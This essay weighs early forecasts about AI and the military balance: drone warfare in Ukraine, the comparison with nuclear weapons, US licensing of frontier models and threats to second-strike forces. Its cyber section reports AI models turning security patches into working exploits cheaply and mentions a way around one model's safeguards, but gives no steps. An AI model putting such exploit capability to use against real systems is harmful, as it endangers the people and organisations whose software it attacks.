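Payne gave two reasons in 2018 for expecting AI to favour the attacker. Attackers choose when and where to fight, and with fast enough machines this initiative alone might overwhelm a defence. People are also loss averse, so they tend to fight harder to keep what they hold than to gain something new, which helps defenders, as the nineteenth-century Prussian war theorist Clausewitz had seen. Payne argued that machines would not be loss averse in this way. Allen and Chan left open which side AI would help in cyber conflict.

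The fighting in Ukraine has so far been evidence against Payne's prediction. Russia attacked for almost all of 2025 and took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. Drones monitor the ground for many kilometres on either side of the front line, so an army can rarely gather troops and vehicles unnoticed. This makes choosing the time and place of an attack much less valuable. Attackers also have to cross open ground, while defenders can stay in cellars.

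Payne's point about loss aversion has hardly been tested. People still decide whether to attack and whether to hold a position, and software that steers a drone for its last 500 metres does not affect either decision. Human pilots also flew the drones that stopped most attacks, so it would be fairer to credit cheap drones than AI with helping the defence on land.

Attackers have done better away from the front. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) described Russia's escalating raids with conventional and jet-powered drones, which Ukraine has tried to stop with interceptor drones. The defender has to protect every target in a huge country because the attacker can choose any of them. Ukraine has the same advantage when it strikes Russia. It was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range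 Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026). In November, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Ukraine was continuing these strikes although Washington had asked it to put front-line defence first.

Long-range raids do damage without taking territory, so they fit Payne's forecast only in part. The middle-strike drones could matter more. Axe writes that they have been hitting Russian supply convoys in a zone about 150 miles deep since spring 2026, and thinks they may prove decisive. Similar attacks helped Russia in early 2025, when its drone units hit the main supply road into the part of Kursk that Ukraine had seized. Russian troops then retook most of that area. If drones can cut off defenders for long enough, the advantage on land could move back towards the attacker.

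Autonomy might also help defenders against long-range raids, because Ukraine needs interceptors ready across the whole country and is short of people to fly them. Most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI when the Kyiv Independent examined them.

### The sceptics

"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War", published by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors in *International Security* in 2022, is the best-known case against a drone revolution. They tested and rejected the claims that drones favour the offence, narrow the gap between strong and weak, and end close combat. They see air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which an aircraft has to avoid detection while it looks for targets that are also hiding. Drones face the same problem even without a pilot on board. They are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and need support from other forces.

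Their cases were the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed a lot of Armenian equipment. But Armenia's air defences were mostly old and poorly suited to detecting drones, and Azerbaijani infantry still had to fight at close quarters for the town of Shusha.

The first months in Ukraine fitted this account well. Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones, which cost millions of dollars each, destroyed Russian vehicles until Russia organised its air defences. The drones then largely vanished from the front. The later fighting fits less well, because FPV drones are too small, cheap and numerous for an army to shoot down with expensive missiles, and fibre-optic cables and AI guidance have made jamming, the other main defence, less effective.

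Calcara and his colleagues could reply that cables and interceptors are new moves in the contest they described. That is fair, but it makes their theory less useful for judging the military balance. Cheap drones that inflict most of the casualties can still revolutionize how armies fight, even if the other side eventually finds a countermeasure to each one.

In "Back in the Trenches" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, noted that some offensives in Ukraine had broken through while others had failed, although the same new technology was present in both. He thought the difference was mainly in how the armies fought, including whether defenders had prepared deep positions and kept reserves, and whether attackers could combine infantry, armour and artillery. He added that tank losses had been heavy in both world wars too.

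This argument is strong for 2022 and 2023. The main reply is that drones were a much smaller part of the war then. As their numbers rose, large breakthroughs became rarer, and troops became harder to disperse or hide. Ukraine's advance into Kursk in August 2024 was an exception that supports Biddle, because surprise and a weakly held border still mattered even though drones were widespread.

Some more recent evidence also supports Biddle's explanation. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credited Ukraine's improved defence partly to better use of drones, but much more to better integration of drones, infantry and artillery. Biddle's explanation also conflicts less with the drone explanation than it seems to, because an army that uses drones well has usually changed how everyone else in it fights.

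### Who gained

Payne predicted in 2018 that AI would favour advanced industrial states. The United States is one of them, but its wealth and good laboratories have not given it a lead in cheap drones. The Pentagon admitted in 2026 that it was far behind Ukraine, and Zakharchenko reported that it planned to order fewer than 200,000 drones by the following February. Comparing drone counts overstates the gap in military power, because a drone that can cross a Ukrainian field is of little use across the Pacific.

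Ukraine was not among the countries Payne named in 2021, and with its large army and a lot of Soviet equipment, it looked more like the countries he expected to struggle. It acquired adoption capacity, in Horowitz's sense, during the war, which gave it an unusually strong reason to reorganise. In 2024, it created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones.

Payne's forecast was more clearly wrong about Turkey. When he said in his Carnegie Council interview that Turkey might struggle, its TB2 drone had already helped its allies in Libya and Azerbaijan, and the drone's maker, Baykar, went on to sell it to more than 30 countries. Turkey built its drone industry in peacetime around larger, reusable aircraft for export, while Ukraine's industry makes millions of disposable drones for its own front. Both cases show that a country with a big, old-fashioned army can also become a leading drone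 power. Nigeria and Iraq, which Payne also said might struggle, have bought armed drones from abroad. These may help them keep up, but there is too little evidence to judge his forecast for them or for Egypt.

Of the countries he expected to gain, Israel best supports his prediction. In June 2025 its agents used drones hidden inside Iran to attack air defences and missile launchers. But on 7 October 2023, Hamas had used cheap commercial drones against Israel, dropping explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border, the sort of advanced equipment that was supposed to replace soldiers. Singapore and Australia, also on his list, have fought no war that would test the claim.

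Allen and Chan were right that armed groups would benefit, and the benefits came quickly. The Houthis in Yemen used drones and missiles to drive much of the world's shipping away from the Red Sea, and American warships fired missiles costing around $2 million each at drones worth a few thousand dollars. However, the Houthis had Iranian help, so their success was partly due to state support.

Myanmar is a better test of what a group can do without such a patron. In late 2023, rebels there used modified commercial drones to bomb army posts and helped capture a large part of the north. The army then bought its own drones and jammers, mostly from China, and by 2025 it was retaking towns.

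## The comparison with nuclear weapons

When Allen and Chan's report came out in July 2017, much of the attention went to its claim that AI could matter as much to national security as nuclear weapons had. Simonite (2017) began his *Wired* article with an older precedent, the major powers' 1899 ban on the military use of aircraft, which they let lapse five years later. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen told him, adding that militaries had come to the same view of AI.

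### Five ratings

Allen and Chan profiled each technology on five points: how destructive it could be, what it costs, how much expertise it takes, how far its civilian and military uses overlap, and how hard it is for outsiders to monitor. The following summary compares their profiles of nuclear weapons and AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | Very high | High, and possibly existential with general AI |
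| Cost | High | Varied, potentially low |
| Complexity | High | Varied, potentially low |
| Dual-use potential | Significant, mainly through nuclear power | High |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Lower, because plants and tests are hard to hide | High |

About eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because they are expensive and difficult to make. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce these materials are big enough for other countries to notice. Allen and Chan called AI a potential "worst-case scenario" because it might do enormous damage without any of these obstacles to acquiring it.

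A technology that is cheap and easy to copy is the worst case for a government trying to control it, but weaker states might well gain from it.

Their scorecard of how well the US government had managed each technology contains a similar tension. They scored keeping America's technological lead as a goal, yet noted that its lead in nuclear weapons never gave a usable advantage. The United States had the only bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate, having the better arsenal was worth even less. So AI could be as important as nuclear weapons and still give the leading country little usable advantage. Having the bomb at all mattered much more than having a better arsenal. North Korea is weak in most other ways, but invading it would be extremely dangerous.

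### Payne's parallels and differences

Payne made the comparison more cautiously in 2018 and listed five parallels. Both technologies depend on difficult science and on experts who must work with soldiers and strategists. In both cases, a few states hold most of the capability, with some secrecy. Both technologies also raise ethical and legal questions about proportionality and control, could rapidly transform strategy and the institutions that carry it out, and could end in catastrophe.

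The differences Payne described matter more for the military balance. Using a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious line, and a strong taboo against it has developed since 1945. Using AI crosses no such line, because a military can use it to schedule repairs, aim a gun or plan a campaign. Payne thought a state with AI could therefore out-escalate a conventionally armed opponent at any level of violence. Nuclear weapons are of little use in small wars, and nuclear powers have lost several to opponents without them.

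Quality may also matter less for nuclear weapons than for AI. A crude bomb still deters, because a single one that reaches a city does unbearable damage, so a state can decide that it has enough nuclear weapons. If even a narrow lead in AI were decisive, as Payne expected, a state would have to keep up with its rivals' AI.

Payne's boldest claim was that AI is more radical than nuclear weapons. He argued that nuclear weapons raised the stakes of war, but strategy still depended on people guessing what other people would do. In the 1950s and 1960s, some theorists tried to make nuclear strategy rational by using game theory, which works out the best moves for perfectly rational players. But in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, leaders were frightened and confused, and worked out what to do as they went. Payne thought AI could take the emotion out of strategy where game theory had failed, because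 a machine has no pride and did not evolve among people. A nonhuman mind might shape strategy for the first time in tens of thousands of years. He saw this as a danger as well as an advantage, since human feeling is not always a weakness in a crisis.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let the losing side in a war destroy the winner. Payne found this overstated. But AI has so far changed what a state can hope to gain from a war far less than nuclear weapons did.

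Payne's claim is also about how states think, which could change completely without shifting the military balance between them. AI systems have turned out less alien than he expected. In 2018 he had in mind game-playing programs that made "altogether inhuman moves". Language models learn from human writing, and those in his 2026 crisis games bluffed and misread each other in fairly human ways.

### Cyberattack and the price of a copy

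Cyberattack is a good test of the ratings for cost and complexity because it needs little hardware. In 2017 a sophisticated hacking campaign required a team of scarce specialists. Allen and Chan expected AI to do much of the specialists' work, so that money rather than skilled labour would limit an attacker. They thought even money might not limit attackers much, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

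In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whole attacks on simulated networks and also reported a significant improvement. The model completed one of these simulations in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

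The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

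This uncertainty weakens Anthropic's claims about its model much more than it weakens Allen and Chan's prediction. If organisations can find more flaws simply by spending more on AI, money has become the main limit, much as Allen and Chan expected.

The low price of exploits also supports them. Software projects often publish a security fix in their public code before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for about $1,000 each. Even a small criminal group could afford that.

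The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly for open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and leading models have become much more expensive since. Yet in October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but someone who downloads a model needs only computers to run it. Nobody can recall the copies either, which is why AISI, as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, described "a persistent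 and irreversible risk of misuse".

Allen and Chan's "varied, potentially low" was therefore a good description of both cost and complexity. The effect on the military balance is much harder to judge. Defenders can use the same models, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. A six-month lag also gives whoever has the best model time to repair its own systems first. And an exploit is only one part of a military operation, since attackers also have to know which systems matter and stay hidden in them until a war starts. If skill becomes less scarce, countries that have invested heavily in training hackers, such as Israel and North Korea, might lose some of their advantage.

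### Radical technology and radical policy

One lesson Allen and Chan drew from history was that radical technology leads governments to consider radical policies. Nuclear weapons are an extreme example. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. That year Congress also gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material and made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had come up with it.

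US policy on AI was much milder until 2026, apart from the export controls on advanced chips that began in 2022. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for government review. The government could then have access to the model for up to 30 days before its release. The order said it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the classified test was just what a workable mandatory system would need.

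Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the move a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using one of them, Claude Fable 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog described export law as a strained fit, partly because the government had a year earlier rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of users vetted by the government.

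Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner notes that this leaves basic questions open, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with other governments. In June, Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory system that no law authorised. So far the government has not needed one, because the companies have cooperated.

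The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who controls a model once the military has it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

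Allen and Chan's lesson has held up well as a forecast of how governments would behave. The measures are still modest by the standards of 1946, since private companies own the models and sell them to the public. They are also weak evidence that AI has effects on the scale of nuclear weapons, because governments respond to fears as well as events. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the motive for withdrawing the models was safety or hostility to Anthropic.

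A government also has less control over the spread of AI than over plutonium it holds. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, delaying an American model gains about that much time at most. Stratfor warned that the restrictions might also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

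### AI and second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. This limits how much any other technology can shift the balance between nuclear powers, because even a state that is losing badly can threaten to destroy the winner. Payne expected it to restrain a country that was pulling ahead in AI, unless AI also helped that country destroy its rival's nuclear forces first. He imagined swarms of underwater robots waiting at ocean chokepoints to detect submarines by tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. He thought AI would improve the chances of a successful first strike against small arsenals, and perhaps larger ones, which would take away weak states' best protection against strong ones.

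In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom could give warning of passing submarines. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, has tried to train software to outperform people at tracking.

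But to destroy the launchers, an attacker has to do more than find them. It has to track every launcher across a large country at once, send the locations to its weapons and strike before the launchers move, while the other side tries to hide them. Underwater robots have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, yet they are small, have little power and can't easily communicate through water. Even watching a known chokepoint would take a very large number of sensors. Better algorithms don't remove these limits, and Horowitz concludes that it is unclear whether AI-driven surveillance will undermine second-strike forces.

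Having many launchers also helps the defender. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per launcher, at least one survives about four times in ten. A slight edge is valuable to a side that needs to win most of its encounters, but a disarming strike has to destroy practically every launcher. However, the chances may not be independent, because a method that detects one camouflaged launcher might also detect the rest. That would make a disarming strike much more plausible.

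*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) presents the more worried view. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research. It took less than ten. But submarine hunting also depends on batteries and undersea communications, which have not improved nearly as fast.

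A state's fear of losing its second strike could be dangerous even if its submarines stay hidden. Horowitz argues that states confident in their nuclear forces have little reason to take risks with AI, while vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on. Horowitz expects such overconfidence to be most likely when a technology is new and its users have not yet learned its limits. Later they may trust it too little and miss out on faster warnings, which could give leaders more time to think.

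He also stresses that there is hardly any evidence yet, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at such an early stage. The claim that AI endangers second-strike capability therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed. A war that began with a false alarm would be a disaster for both sides rather than a shift in the balance between them.

### How far the comparison helps

Defenders of the comparison can fairly say that it was meant to warn governments, before the technology matured, that they would need new institutions and ideas, as they had after 1945, and not to equate the destructive power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. Strategists argued for years before they worked out why a nuclear force had to be able to survive a first strike, and thinking about military AI is at a similarly early stage. The prospect of superintelligence has also renewed interest in the comparison. Modern War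 Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that many people now ask whether superintelligence would be a turning point like the first atomic test. An AI that helped to build better AI could turn a short lead into a long one, which the American bombs of 1945 could not do.

Critics can reply that this describes an AI that does not yet exist, and that the comparison misleads about the kind that does. Horowitz's older comparison with electricity better fits AI's many small uses. His 2026 article still puts adoption first and calls leadership in the technology "less than half the battle". The nuclear comparison can also mislead by suggesting that countries either have AI or don't, and that inspectors could count it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) doubts that states could verify limits on AI even within nuclear forces, however intrusive the inspections.

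Both sides are partly right, but the critics have the stronger case on the military balance. Nuclear weapons deter partly because everyone knows what they do, and a country can test one without making the rest of its arsenal less effective. Much of what AI adds to military power is harder to demonstrate. For example, a state that reveals a new way into its rival's computers also shows the rival what to repair.
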